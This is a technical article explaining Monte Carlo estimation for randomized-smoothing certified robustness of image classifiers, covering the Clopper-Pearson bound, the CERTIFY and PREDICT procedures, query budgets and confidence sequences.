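# Monte Carlo Estimation of Smoothed Classifiers: Random and Boundary-Guided Sampling

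## What a smoothed classifier is and why its output must be estimated

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier's predictions provably stable. It uses an existing model, usually a neural network that sorts images into classes, to build a second classifier. The second classifier returns the class that the original model predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. A theorem converts the frequency of that class into a distance within which no change to the input can alter the second classifier's prediction. Nobody can calculate this frequency exactly for a neural network, so practitioners estimate it by Monte Carlo, running the network on many noisy copies of the input and counting the predictions for each class. Almost all of them draw the noise at random. Rare-event estimation, the branch of statistics that deals with failures too infrequent to count without a very large number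 of samples, can instead concentrate the noise where the network's prediction changes.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, often too small for a person to notice, chosen to make a model misclassify it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that such changes are easy to construct, since the search for them uses much the same gradient descent that trains the models, and that defences built against one attack tend to fail against the next. A certified defence rules out a whole family of attacks at once, such as every perturbation shorter than some length, called the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues stress that a certificate only bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that the prediction itself may be wrong. For example, a classifier that returns one class everywhere, with a constant probability of 0.75, is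 useless but receives a certificate at every input.

### The two classifiers and the radius

Write an input as a vector x of d numbers; a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 3,072. The base classifier f is the original model, and one evaluation of f on one input is a query. The smoothing noise ε is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every coordinate independently. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often under this noise:

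g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Call that class c_A and its probability p_A, the top-class probability. The runner-up has probability p_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns c_A at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where distance means L2 distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. The function Φ takes a number z and returns the probability that a standard Gaussian variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the corresponding point, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

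Most work uses a shorter form. The runner-up can never have more than the probability that c_A leaves over, so 1 − p_A can stand in for p_B, and because Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p) the two terms merge into

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

This form yields a radius only when p_A exceeds one half, so with many classes it can lose a radius that the long form would give. At p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.10, for example, the long form gives a radius of 0.58σ and the short form gives none. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, follows the literature in using the short form. The short form leaves a single unknown, p_A, or equivalently the failure probability q = 1 − p_A.

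The probability p_A, measured at x, constrains what g can return at another point x + δ. Suppose an opponent may design f freely, provided that f returns c_A with probability p_A around x, and wants g to fail at x + δ. The opponent must choose a region for a wrong class that has probability q under the Gaussian centred on x and as much probability as possible under the Gaussian centred on x + δ. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing, the best region consists of the points where the ratio of the second density to the first is highest. For two Gaussians of equal width, that ratio at a point z equals exp(δᵀz/σ² + b), where b is a constant, so it depends only on how far z lies along δ. The opponent therefore assigns the wrong class to everything beyond a certain point in that direction, which gives the worst possible f a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ.

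The rest is arithmetic on a line. For the region beyond the boundary to have probability q, the boundary must lie at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. A step of length ‖δ‖ straight towards it leaves c_A with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). No other f with the same p_A does worse, and hence the guarantee holds for every f, whatever its architecture. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use this same expression directly, as a lower bound on the smoothed probability after a shift of given length.

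If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2 and R is about 1.0. The top class keeps at least Φ(1) = 0.84 of the probability after a shift of 0.5, and at least about one half after a shift of 1.0. Cohen and colleagues explain that, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a radius of 1.0 corresponds to changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. A larger σ increases R if p_A stays the same, but the added noise also destroys image content. In their ImageNet experiments, the accuracy of g on clean images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

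The formula is tight, meaning that p_A alone cannot justify a larger radius, because the flat-boundary classifier has the same p_A and fails just beyond R. For a two-class linear f, the formula is also exact, since g coincides with f and R equals the true distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, R can be much smaller than the true distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional f that returns the wrong class only inside an interval around x. With σ = 1 and an interval reaching 0.61 to either side, the top class has probability 0.54 at x and the formula certifies a radius of 0.1. Yet g predicts the same class everywhere, because a Gaussian centered at any point has at most 46% of its mass in the interval. In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) attribute such losses to the curvature of the decision boundary,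 which cannot be determined from p_A. Using uniform instead of Gaussian smoothing noise on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they found signs of this loss at nearly half of the correctly classified points.

### Why p_A has to be estimated, and from below

The probability p_A is the Gaussian mass of the region where f returns c_A. If f is linear, that region is a half-space and p_A = Φ(distance to the boundary/σ). For a neural network, we have no such description of the region. Querying f gives the class at only one point, and a grid with just two values per coordinate would need 2^3,072 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, a number with more than 900 digits. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) state in *RRISE* that p_A has no closed form, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) treats both p_A and p_B as intractable expectations.

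Complexity theory also suggests that p_A is hard to compute exactly. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that any logical formula can be translated into a network whose output is positive exactly on the inputs that satisfy the formula, so measuring the volume of those inputs amounts to counting the formula's solutions. Exact measurement is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. The result applies to uniformly distributed inputs, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) makes explicit, and it concerns the hardest networks, so it doesn't prove that p_A under Gaussian noise is impractical to compute exactly for a particular trained classifier. Still, no one has a practical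 method for large classifiers. The known way around the problem is to change the noise. Voráček notes that if the smoothing distribution has only a small, finite set of values, one can query them all and obtain the probability exactly.

Overestimating p_A is much worse than underestimating it, because it can produce a false certificate. Suppose that the true p_A is 0.977, so that R is 1.0 at σ = 0.5. An estimate of 0.95 gives a radius of 0.82, which is valid but smaller than it could be. An estimate of 0.99 gives 1.16, and in the worst case perturbations with lengths between 1.0 and 1.16 change the prediction despite the certificate. An inflated radius is a risk in practice too. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier at inputs they had certified, and found a class-changing perturbation within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of them and within twice the radius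 for 53%.

Because R rises with p_A, putting any lower bound on p_A into the formula gives a lower bound on R, and the theorem still holds with the bound in place of the true value. However, the random queries can be so favourable that the supposed lower bound lies above p_A. As in Voráček, the error level α caps the probability of this overestimation. It is usually controlled with the Clopper-Pearson bound, which turns a count of agreeing answers into a lower limit on the probability of that answer.

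A sound estimate does not guarantee a valid certificate if the computation departs from the theorem's assumptions. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a base classifier that uses rounding to recognise noisy copies of one input. The standard procedure, with 100,000 samples, certified a radius of 1.26 around that input, although the prediction changes at a distance of about 0.8. The error came from finite-precision arithmetic rather than an unlucky draw, so more samples would not have helped.

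### Noise as a length and a direction

The density of the smoothing noise at ε depends only on the length ‖ε‖. Rotating the noise therefore leaves its distribution unchanged, so the direction u = ε/‖ε‖ is uniform over the unit sphere and independent of the length. One can produce the same noise by drawing a length L from the distribution of σ times a chi variable with d degrees of freedom, drawing u uniformly from the unit sphere, and setting ε = L u. For d = 3,072 and σ = 0.5, the length stays close to 27.7, far longer than the radius of 1.0 in the example above.

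With this split, the failure probability q is the average of q(u) over uniformly random directions u, where q(u) is the probability, over the random length L alone, that f returns a class other than c_A at x + L u. Random sampling draws a new u and L for every query, with all directions equally likely. Choosing a direction means fixing u or drawing it from a distribution that favours some directions, typically because they lead to the decision boundary. Along a fixed u, the problem is one-dimensional. If the output of f changes only once along that ray, a few queries locate the crossing, and q(u) can be computed from the known distribution of L without counting failures. But q is an average over all directions, and a chosen direction is by construction not typical.

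### Smoothing noise and sampling distribution

Estimating g involves two distributions, which are the same in random sampling. The smoothing noise is part of the definition of g, so changing it produces a different classifier with different predictions. The sampling distribution generates the noisy copies used to learn about f. Ettedgui and colleagues also distinguish the noise that is part of the smoothed classifier from noises used only to gather information about the base classifier.

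A flat boundary shows what happens when the sampled noise differs, without anyone noticing, from the noise that defines the smoothed classifier. If the boundary lies at distance 1.0 from x, with σ = 0.5 and d = 3,072, then q is 0.023 and the correct radius is 1.0. Suppose the noise vectors keep their random lengths, all close to 27.7, but all point straight at the boundary, along its normal (the perpendicular direction). Every copy then crosses, the estimate of q is 1, and no certificate results. If they all point the opposite way, no copy crosses, the estimate of p_A is 1, and the claimed radius keeps growing as more samples are drawn. Each count correctly estimates a probability under some other noise, and so describes some other smoothed classifier, for which nobody has derived R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*,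 found on CIFAR-10 that uncorrected draws from the wrong distribution gave wrong radii, often too large.

Adapting the smoothing noise itself to each input is a separate and difficult problem. If σ varies with x, the Gaussians at x and x + δ have different widths, so the density ratio no longer depends only on position along δ, and the worst-case boundary becomes a sphere. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, showed that earlier methods of this type lacked formal guarantees. They also showed that σ can vary only a little between points if the argument is to certify them. For a CIFAR-10 image with p_A = 0.999, it cannot certify any neighbouring point whose σ is less than 0.953 times the σ at the image.

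If only the sampling distribution changes, g stays the same and importance weights can correct the estimate. Each noisy copy gets a weight w(ε), the smoothing-noise density at ε divided by the sampling density at ε, and copies that f does not assign to c_A count as zero. The average over all copies then has expectation p_A, provided that the sampling distribution can reach every place where f returns c_A under the smoothing noise. Weights cannot correct the flat-boundary example, because all its copies lie on one line and the rest of the space is never queried. A correct expectation is also not enough for a certificate, which needs a lower bound on p_A that fails with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues decided against a technique from Webb and colleagues that estimates robustness to noise more efficiently than plain Monte Carlo, because it appeared to lack formal high-probability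 guarantees.

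## Estimating the output with random directions

Random sampling makes the high-probability guarantee easy to obtain. Each query returns c_A with probability p_A, independently of the others, so the number of times c_A appears in n queries follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Exact confidence bounds for this distribution have been known since 1934. Cohen and colleagues used this approach in two procedures: PREDICT, which estimates the class g(x), and CERTIFY, which returns a class and a certified radius.

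### Prediction, with the option to abstain

PREDICT takes the base classifier f, the noise level σ, the input x, a number of queries n and an error level α.

1. Draw n independent noise vectors from the smoothing noise and query f at each noisy copy of x.
2. Count the answers for each class. Let n_A be the largest count and n_B the second largest.
3. Compute the probability that n_A + n_B tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as n_A to n_B, in either direction.
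4. If that probability is at most α, return the class with the largest count. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no class.

The fair coin represents the case in which the two leading classes are equally likely and one leads only by chance. With n = 100 and α = 0.001, PREDICT returns a class at a split of 67 to 33, since a fair coin produces a split at least that uneven with probability 0.0009. At 66 to 34 the probability is 0.0018, so PREDICT abstains. By a result of Hung and Fithian on finding the most likely of several categories, PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α, even though it uses the same queries to pick the leading class and test its lead.

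A few queries are enough to estimate the output of the smoothed classifier g. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues found that PREDICT abstained on 12% of images at n = 100, 4% at n = 1,000 and 1% at n = 10,000. Accuracy rose only from 65% to 69% over that range, because most of the abstentions at n = 100 were on images that g misclassifies. A prediction with 100 queries took 0.15 seconds.

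An attacker can exploit abstention. The certificate covers g, but users see the output of PREDICT. A perturbation slightly shorter than R can reduce the top class to just over half of the answers and raise the runner-up to just under half. g then still returns c_A, as certified, but PREDICT will usually abstain. For users concerned about this, Cohen and colleagues suggest a modified theorem that certifies a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a margin over the others.

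### Certification, with two separate samples

CERTIFY needs more queries, because it has to measure p_A and not merely establish which class leads.

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies, query f at each, and take the most frequent class as the guess for c_A.
2. Discard those answers. Draw n fresh noisy copies, query f at each, and count how many answers equal the guessed class.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on the probability of the guessed class, with error level α.
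4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the guessed class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

With the usual settings of n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image using ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. That is about 900 queries a second. A CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds with a 110-layer network on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. They do not name the card used for the ImageNet timing, although they trained the ImageNet network on four RTX 2080 Ti cards. At these speeds, certifying their 500 ImageNet images takes about 15 hours, and certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes about 42 hours.

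The two samples are separate because the chosen class's count is no longer binomial if the same sample was used to choose the class. Suppose that f returns two classes with probability 0.5 each. Over 100 queries, a class fixed in advance collects 50 answers on average, but the winning class collects 54. Each class has a chance of up to α of receiving a bound above its true probability. If either bound is inflated, choosing the winner from the same queries selects that class, so the chance of a false certificate rises to as much as 2α. Choosing the class from earlier queries avoids this bias because the fresh sample plays no part in the choice.

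The first sample can be small because CERTIFY nearly always abstains after a wrong guess. A class other than c_A has a true probability of at most one half, so its bound exceeds one half with probability at most α. In practice f tends to return the same class for most samples, and 100 queries, which add 0.1% to the total, are usually enough to identify it.

The error level α applies to each input separately. If someone certifies 10,000 images at α = 0.001, up to ten of the radii may be too large on average, and the procedure doesn't identify which ones. Published curves of certified accuracy (the share of test images that a procedure classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius) normally don't account for these errors. Cohen and colleagues derived a correction that gives a lower bound on the true certified accuracy, and called the difference negligible. For 500 images, with both α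 and the correction's own error level at 0.001, their formula subtracts about one percentage point.

### What it costs to replace p_B by 1 − p_A

CERTIFY bounds only p_A and uses the short form of the radius. Cohen and colleagues justified this by observing that most answers other than c_A go to a single class, in which case the short form gives up little. The loss depends on p_A. At p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.005, the long form of the radius gives 2.45σ and the short form 2.33σ, a loss of 5%. At p_A = 0.70 and p_B = 0.10, the long form gives 0.90σ and the short form 0.52σ, a loss of more than 40%. Voráček measured the effect on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, where many images have a modest p_A. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the short form and 0.61 when he also bounded p_B.

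Bounding p_B requires a second confidence bound, and the two bounds must share the error level α. Voráček uses part of α for a lower bound on p_A and the rest for an upper bound on the probability of the class observed second most often, and reports that how α is divided hardly matters. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reject this kind of split. They argue that the bounds for different classes depend on each other, that α/2 for each bound is therefore too lenient, and that a valid procedure must divide α by the number of classes compared (the Bonferroni correction).

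If a separate sample has fixed the top class, though, Voráček's reasoning still seems to hold despite the objection. The class observed second most often has at least as many answers as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is at least as high as the runner-up's. The procedure can then fail only if the bound on p_A or the bound for the true runner-up fails. The probabilities of these two failures add up to at most α, regardless of how the counts depend on each other. The stricter division would be necessary if the bounds had to hold for every class at once.

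Delattre and colleagues nevertheless offer a useful procedure called class partitioning. A first sample of 100 queries identifies the top class and the runner-up, and all remaining classes go into one pool. As long as the pool has more answers than the runner-up, its most frequent class becomes a separate group. A fresh sample then gives a lower bound for the top class and an upper bound for every other group, each with error level α divided by the number of groups. The highest upper bound replaces p_B. This is safe because no class in the pool can be more probable than the whole pool.

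On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the procedure typically needed only three to five groups. When all n = 10,000 queries return the same class, dividing α = 0.001 by 1,000 classes limits the radius to 2.99σ, dividing it by five groups gives 3.14σ, and the short form, which does not divide α, gives 3.20σ. In the experiments of Delattre and colleagues, the short form did best at low noise, where f returns the same class for almost every query, and bounds on all classes did best at high noise. Class partitioning stayed close to the better of the two and beat both at intermediate noise levels.

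They describe their intervals as having "exact coverage". Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the true value, and they call an interval exact if its coverage is at least 1 − α, not necessarily equal to it. The ordinary bound in CERTIFY also meets this definition.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

For step 3 of CERTIFY, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper-Pearson bound. If k of n queries returned the guessed class, the bound is the smallest p for which

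P(Binomial(n, p) ≥ k) > α.

The bound excludes any smaller p because a count of k or more would then have probability at most α. The bound exceeds the true probability in at most a fraction α of runs.

Suppose that 98 of 100 queries agree. The true p_A could still be 0.95, since 98 or more queries would then agree with probability 0.12. That probability falls to 0.001 at p_A = 0.893, which is therefore the lower bound for α = 0.001. This bound gives a radius of 1.24σ, whereas the raw proportion of 0.98 would have given 2.05σ. With σ = 0.5, the user can claim a radius of 0.62 instead of 1.03.

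More queries close this gap, as the right half of the table shows. The left half gives the best case, in which all queries agree. All values are for α = 0.001.

| Queries n | Bound, all agree | Radius, all agree | Bound, 2% disagree | Radius, 2% disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9333 | 1.50σ | 0.893 | 1.24σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ | 0.962 | 1.78σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.975 | 1.96σ |
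| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ | 0.979 | 2.03σ |

When 2% of the answers disagree, 100,000 queries recover almost the whole 2.05σ, and 10,000 queries recover 96% of it. For an input like this one, sampling can therefore often stop well before the standard 100,000 queries.

### The ceiling when every query agrees

If k = n, the condition in the definition becomes pⁿ > α, so the bound is α^(1/n) and the radius is

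R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

No outcome can produce a larger radius for the given n and α, even if f returns c_A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. The same limit applies to any other valid bound computed from the counts alone. A bound above α^(1/n) would be wrong for a classifier whose p_A lies between α^(1/n) and that bound, and such a classifier produces n agreeing answers with probability above α.

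The ceiling rises very slowly with the number of queries, n. For large n, α^(1/n) is about ln(1/α)/n below 1, or 6.9/n for α = 0.001, and shrinking that gap tenfold increases Φ⁻¹ only modestly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 queries adds 0.61σ, and the next tenfold increase adds 0.54σ. Cohen and colleagues estimate that a 4σ radius takes roughly 100,000 queries, but their formula gives about 218,000. A 5σ radius takes 24 million, or more than seven hours for one ImageNet image at their speed. The error level α matters much less. At n = 100,000, making α a thousand times smaller lowers the ceiling only from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

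In published results, the share of images certified drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the ceiling is a radius of 0.95, and Cohen and colleagues certified 25% of the test images at radius 0.75 and none at 1.0. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, where the ceiling is 1.91, the share fell from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at 2.0. Many of these images may well be robust at larger radii, but the sample is too small to prove it. A larger σ raises the ceiling, but the added noise reduces accuracy.

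The same limit casts doubt on a result in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025). The paper bounds the difference between the top two class probabilities jointly instead of bounding each one separately. This can increase the certified radius slightly because α doesn't have to be split between two bounds. But the reported certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at exactly 53.8% at every listed radius from 3.0 to 4.5, while separate Clopper-Pearson bounds give zero from 3.0 onwards. Even if all n queries agree, a joint bound cannot exclude the case where p_A = α^(1/n) and the runner-up has all the remaining probability. At n = 100, a joint bound could raise the maximum certified radius from 1.45σ to 1.50σ, which is far too little to explain the plateau. The result should not be relied on until someone reproduces it.

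### A randomized version of the bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound is the best bound a fixed rule can give, but it leaves part of the error level α unused. Voráček explains that n queries have only n + 1 possible counts, and so only n + 1 possible bounds, which means the chance of overestimation can equal α for at most n + 1 values of p_A. The chance is smaller for all other values, and it is zero for p_A above α^(1/n) because no count yields a bound that high.

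His remedy is to draw one extra random number W, uniform between 0 and 1, and to take the smallest p for which

P(Binomial(n, p) > k) + W · P(Binomial(n, p) = k) > α.

At W = 1 this is the ordinary bound. A smaller W makes the left side smaller, so p must be larger for the condition to hold. The randomized bound is therefore never below the ordinary one for the same count. When k is less than n, the randomized bound falls between the ordinary bounds for k and k + 1.

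Voráček illustrates the gain with n = 2 and α = 0.05, for which the three ordinary bounds are 0, 0.025 and 0.224. If the true probability is 0.5, all three are below it, so the permitted 5% of errors goes unused. The randomized bound exceeds 0.5 when both queries agree and W is at most 0.2. These events have probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, so the bound is too high with probability 0.05, exactly the permitted level. He proves that the error probability equals the permitted level for every n and every true probability. He also uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma to show that no other valid bound is better at excluding values below the true one.

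The improvement is greatest near p_A = 1, where the ordinary bound is most conservative and Φ⁻¹ is steepest. If all queries agree, the bound becomes (α/W)^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this raises the radius from 3.81σ to at least 3.84σ in half of such runs, and to at least 4.07σ in one run in a hundred. The sharp drop in the accuracy curve becomes gradual, as Voráček found on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.12. For an input with 2,000 disagreeing answers, neighbouring counts have almost the same bound, so W makes no practical difference.

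A user may still dislike a certificate that depends on W, which is unrelated to the classifier. Two runs with identical counts can return different radii. If W falls below α and all queries agree, no p satisfies the condition, so the bound becomes 1 and the radius is infinite. This can happen for any p_A above zero. It is consistent with the guarantee, since such draws occur with probability at most α. However, the guarantee no longer holds if one redraws W until the radius looks good, so one must draw W once and keep it.

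### Why input dimension does not matter

None of these formulas contains the input dimension d. Each query records only whether f returns c_A for a noisy image, and the number of times it does is Binomial(n, p_A) whether the image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, or 150,528, as in a 224 × 224 colour image. The observed proportion has standard deviation √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n) in both cases. Random sampling doesn't need the exponentially many points of a grid because it estimates one average rather than mapping the region where f returns c_A.

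Dimension still matters indirectly, because larger images usually make each query slower, and they also change p_A. Cohen and colleagues point out that higher-resolution images remain recognizable under stronger noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier that first shrinks the image this way can use twice the σ with the same p_A and certify twice the radius.

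Random sampling becomes less accurate, relative to the failure probability q, when q is small. With n queries, the relative error of the estimate (its standard deviation divided by q) is √((1 − q)/(nq)), or roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. At q = 0.023, 100,000 queries produce about 2,300 failures and a relative error of 2%. At q = 0.00001, they produce one failure on average and a relative error of 100%. The true radius is then 4.26σ, well above the 3.81σ ceiling, and reducing the relative error to 10% would take about ten million queries.

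## Deciding how many random samples to draw

Most certification runs use 100,000 queries for every input, whether it is easy or hard. According to Park and colleagues, certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, from April 2026, still lists 10,000 to 100,000 queries per input as typical for a tight bound.

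The number of queries an input needs depends on what the user wants to know. One task is to find the largest radius that can be certified. Extra queries nearly always help a little, so the user has to decide when the remaining gain is too small to justify more. The other task is to decide whether a radius r, chosen in advance, holds at this input. Sampling can then stop once the answer is clear. Voráček calls this second task by far the most common in the robustness literature.

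### Accepting a slightly smaller radius

For the first task, the simplest saving is to use fewer queries everywhere and accept smaller radii. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, worked out how much radius this costs. For α = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson bound lies on average about 3.09 standard deviations of the observed proportion below p_A. The expected radius is therefore roughly

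R_n ≈ σΦ⁻¹(p_A − 3.09 √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n)).

At p_A = 0.95 the true radius is 1.64σ. The formula gives 1.58σ for 10,000 queries (4% less), 1.47σ for 1,000 (11% less) and 1.19σ for 100 (28% less).

Seferis and colleagues find that, averaged over inputs with p_A above 0.8, the fraction of the radius lost with n queries is about 5.1/√n, or 5% at 10,000 queries, 16% at 1,000 and 51% at 100. They treat a coefficient that depends on p_A as constant. Their expression for it changes little between p_A = 0.8 and 0.99, but at 0.999 it is about 70% larger than the constant, so inputs with the largest radii lose more than the rule predicts.

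Seferis and colleagues then measured the loss on the trained networks of Cohen and colleagues. Cutting queries from 10,000 to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13 to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 30% on ImageNet, depending on σ. Cutting them to 100 reduced it by about half on both. They summarize their results as cutting queries by one or two orders of magnitude for a loss of commonly about 20%. That figure is fair for a cut to 1,000 queries but too low for a cut from 10,000 to 100. It holds whether the cut to 1,000 starts from 10,000 or 100,000, since their rule puts the difference between those starting points at only a few per cent.

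Cutting the number of queries equally for every input is also wasteful, because it barely reduces the certified radius for some inputs and greatly reduces it for others. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) instead fix the acceptable loss of radius and let the number of queries vary. With a permitted loss of 0.05, their method works as follows.

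1. Before looking at any input, compute a table. For each possible p_A, it lists the smallest number of queries whose expected radius is within 0.05 of the radius expected from 100,000.
2. For a given input, draw 1,000 pilot queries and compute a two-sided confidence interval for p_A.
3. Look up both ends of the interval in the table and take the larger number.
4. Draw the queries still missing from that number, and compute the lower bound from all of them, including the pilot.

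The table doesn't depend on the classifier or the data, and computing it took less than a second. On 500 ImageNet images with σ = 1, the method used an average of 26,000 queries per image and cut the total time from 962 to 250 minutes. The average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, was 0.958. Giving every image 26,000 queries took equally long but lowered the average radius to 0.917, and one image lost 0.35 of its radius. With input-specific query counts, no image lost more than 0.05.

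The gain comes from moving queries to inputs with a high p_A, where each additional query adds most to the radius. At radius 3.5, the method certified 13.4% of the images. The uniform budget certified none, because 26,000 queries cannot certify a radius above 3.46σ even if they all agree. Inputs with a low p_A receive fewer queries, and at radius 1.0 the method certified 31.8% of the images, compared with 32.6% for the uniform budget. Chen and colleagues also tried limiting the loss to a percentage of each radius, which protects small radii better but saves fewer queries. A limit of 1% still required about 67,000 queries per image.

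The last step has a statistical flaw. The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the number of queries is fixed in advance, but here that number depends on the pilot answers, which also enter the final count. The chance of a false certificate can therefore exceed α. The excess is probably small when the pilot is a small part of the total, but the procedure doesn't bound it. Leaving the pilot out of the final count would restore the guarantee but require 1,000 more queries per image, about 4% of the average.

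### The fewest queries that can certify a given radius

For the second task, write p_r = Φ(r/σ). The radius r holds if p_A is at least p_r, so the user can certify r once the lower bound on p_A reaches p_r. The quickest route is a run in which every query agrees, when the bound equals α^(1/n). Setting α^(1/n) ≥ Φ(r/σ) and taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(Φ(r/σ)).

For α = 0.001, the minimum is 40 queries at r = σ, 301 at 2σ, about 5,100 at 3σ and about 218,000 at 4σ. The usual 100,000 queries are over 300 times the minimum for 2σ but less than half the minimum for 4σ.

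A fixed plan with the minimum number is fragile, however. At 2σ, a single disagreement among the 301 queries makes the certificate fail, and a plan that tolerates one disagreement needs 402 queries. Most users would want to start small and draw more only if necessary. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, turned this idea into a staged test. After guessing the top class as in CERTIFY, it runs up to four stages with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh queries. In each stage:

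1. Compute a lower bound on p_A with error level α/4. If it reaches p_r, certify the radius and stop.
2. Otherwise, compute an upper bound on p_A. If it is below p_r, give up on this radius and stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next stage, or abstain if this was the last.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance that any of the four lower bounds is too high to at most α. The last stage uses 120,000 queries because a bound at level α/4 needs about 20% more agreeing answers to certify what 100,000 queries certify at level α. Errors in the upper bounds never create a false certificate, but they can make the procedure give up too early on a radius that more sampling could have certified. A separate error level, β, limits the probability of this.

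On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and r = 0.25, the first stage settled 75% of the images, and only 3% needed the last stage. Using a network trained on noisy images, Horváth and colleagues measured a 20-fold reduction from 100,000 queries per image. From their figures, the average was about 4,900 queries per image, and nearly three quarters of all queries were used in the last stage on that 3% of images. At r = 0.75, which is 3σ, the reduction was only sixfold. The first two stages can only reject images at that radius, because even 1,000 agreeing answers are too few to certify it.

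### Why repeated checking breaks an ordinary bound

The correction is necessary because each extra check is another chance to make a false claim. Suppose f returns the guessed class for some input with probability exactly one half, so any positive radius would be a false claim. With α = 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson bound exceeds one half if the guessed class is returned by all of 10 queries, at least 13 of 14, or at least 16 of 18. These events have probabilities of 0.00098, 0.00092 and 0.00066, so a user who plans only one of these checks stays within the permitted error level. A user who runs all three in turn as the sample grows, stopping at the first success, makes a false claim with probability 0.0019, almost twice the permitted level.

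Checking more often makes a false claim more likely. By the law of the iterated logarithm, a running average eventually deviates from its true value by more than any fixed number of standard deviations. A user who checks after every query and never gives up is therefore certain to make a false claim, although this may take an enormous number of queries. Voráček also points out that a user whose test is still inconclusive after 100,000 queries has used up the whole error level, leaving none for a second test.

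A confidence sequence solves both problems. It gives an interval after every query, and the probability that any of these intervals misses p_A is at most α. The user can check the interval as often as they like, stop for any reason, or draw more samples than planned. Voráček builds such sequences in two ways.

### A confidence sequence from the union bound

The first construction extends the staged test to infinitely many stages. It computes a new interval only when the number of queries reaches a power of two, and keeps the previous interval until then. The interval at 2^k queries has error level α/(k(k + 1)), and these levels (α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on) add up to α. Each new interval uses all the queries made so far. This is valid because the union bound holds however strongly the intervals depend on each other. The staged test could reuse its earlier queries for the same reason.

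Updating rarely keeps the intervals narrow. With an update after every query, the error levels must shrink so fast that the interval's width after t queries is of order √((ln(1/α) + ln t)/t). With updates at powers of two, ln t becomes ln ln t, which hardly grows, and Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In practice, doubling the sample between updates is too coarse, since an input may be ready for a decision just after an update and then have to wait for the next one. In his experiments, the sample grew by 10% between updates.

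The freedom to stop requires extra queries. If all answers agree and the target radius is 2σ, the doubling scheme certifies it after 512 queries, whereas a test planned for exactly this outcome needs 301.

### A confidence sequence from betting

The second construction takes each candidate value p for the probability that f returns the guessed class, and bets against it. A winning bet that f returns the guessed class pays 1/p times the stake, and a winning bet that it doesn't pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If p is the true probability, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence that p is wrong.

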